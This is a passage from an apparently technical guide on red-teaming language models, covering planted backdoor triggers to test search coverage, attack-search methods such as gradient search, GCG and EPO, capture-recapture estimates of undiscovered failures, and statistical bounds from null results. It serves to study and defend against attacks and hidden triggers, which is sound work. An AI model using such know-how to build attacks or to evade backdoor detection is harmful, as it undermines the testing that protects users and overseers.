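A tester can look for gaps by planting triggers in test models, choosing some that the proposer writes readily and some that it rarely writes. A useful set might include a common phrase, a rare but natural one, an arbitrary string, a phrase in another language, and a condition that needs two separate details. Before the search, the tester should sample the proposer to see how often it writes each trigger unprompted. If the hybrid recovers only the triggers the proposer often writes, it has the same gaps as the proposer. The people who choose the triggers should not use the same language model to think of them, or the test will leave out the triggers that the proposer also misses.

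The tester can then repeat the search with proposers from different model families, and also without a proposer, starting from random tokens or human-written text. The runs without a proposer will probably find fewer failures for the same computation. They are meant to reveal kinds of failure that the other runs miss, so the tester should judge them by the new kinds they find rather than by their success rate.

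None of this works unless the program records where each failure came from. For every candidate, it should save the source of the starting text, any examples or description the proposer saw, each operator that changed the text, and the kind of input before and after refinement. Without this record, the program might credit the proposer with a failure that gradient search discovered and the proposer later paraphrased.

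Recording which source found each failure also allows a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many they catch both times. By the same method, if one source finds 36 kinds of failure, another finds 9, and 5 are the same, the estimated total is 36 × 9 / 5, or about 65 kinds. Together the two sources have found 40, so about 25 remain.

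The estimate assumes that the sources work independently and that all kinds of failure are equally easy to find. Two similar language models can badly violate the first assumption. If they find 36 and 30 kinds and share 27, the same formula gives a total of 40, of which they have found 39. The search looks almost complete, but the overlap may only mean that both models propose the same tests. Agreement between sources suggests a nearly complete search only if there is some other reason to believe that they miss different failures.

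### What finding nothing supports

If a search finds no failures, the simplest case to interpret is one in which every try was independent and came from the same proposer with the same settings. Let p be the chance that one try produces a failure. The chance of seeing none in N tries is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

After 20,000 tries without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700. This bound applies only to the proposer, instructions, target model and judge used in the test. If the judge recognises only half of all failures, the bound on the real rate doubles to 6/N. If the tries come from a fixed mixture of sources, the bound applies to the mixture as a whole, and a source that supplied 4,000 of the tries has a much weaker bound of about 1 in 1,300.

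The bound does not hold for the individual candidates in an adaptive search, because each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. In the extreme case, a search that gets stuck and tests almost the same prompt 20,000 times provides little more information than a single test. Adaptive search is often still the better way to find failures, although a null result is harder to interpret. In a comparison by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker that could learn from each reply succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

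A tester can still bound the chance of finding a failure by counting whole runs instead of candidates. If 20 independent runs of 1,000 candidates each find nothing, the chance that another such run would find a failure is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. The much smaller bound of 1 in 6,700 per candidate isn't justified, because it treats all 20,000 candidates as independent when only the runs were.

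Neither bound gives the failure rate in ordinary use, because users don't write the way a proposer does. If the tester knew that users write any given input at most 100 times as often as the proposer does, the bound from 20,000 independent tries would rise from 0.015% to 1.5% of inputs. But nobody knows this ratio, and it has no limit for inputs that the proposer never writes. Testing can also overstate the failure rate, since a proposer that searches for failures may cause them far more often than users do. Even a correct bound of 0.015% would allow up to 150 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

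OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how much a low failure rate depends on the source of the tests. GPT-Red, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained, succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against this model in scenarios from a 2025 competition. But GPT-5.6 had already been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A set of attacks that people wrote for the competition also failed, and the one apparent success was a grading error. This is useful evidence from another source, but those people wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt to it.

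Planted triggers help to decide how much weight a null result deserves. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model contains a hidden trigger of some kind. If the search recovers 90% of planted triggers of that kind and then finds nothing, the probability falls to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If the search recovers only 5% of them, the probability falls from 20% to about 19%. If it recovers none, as happened with EPO and GCG on three-token passwords, a null result provides no evidence about that kind of trigger, however many candidates the search tested.
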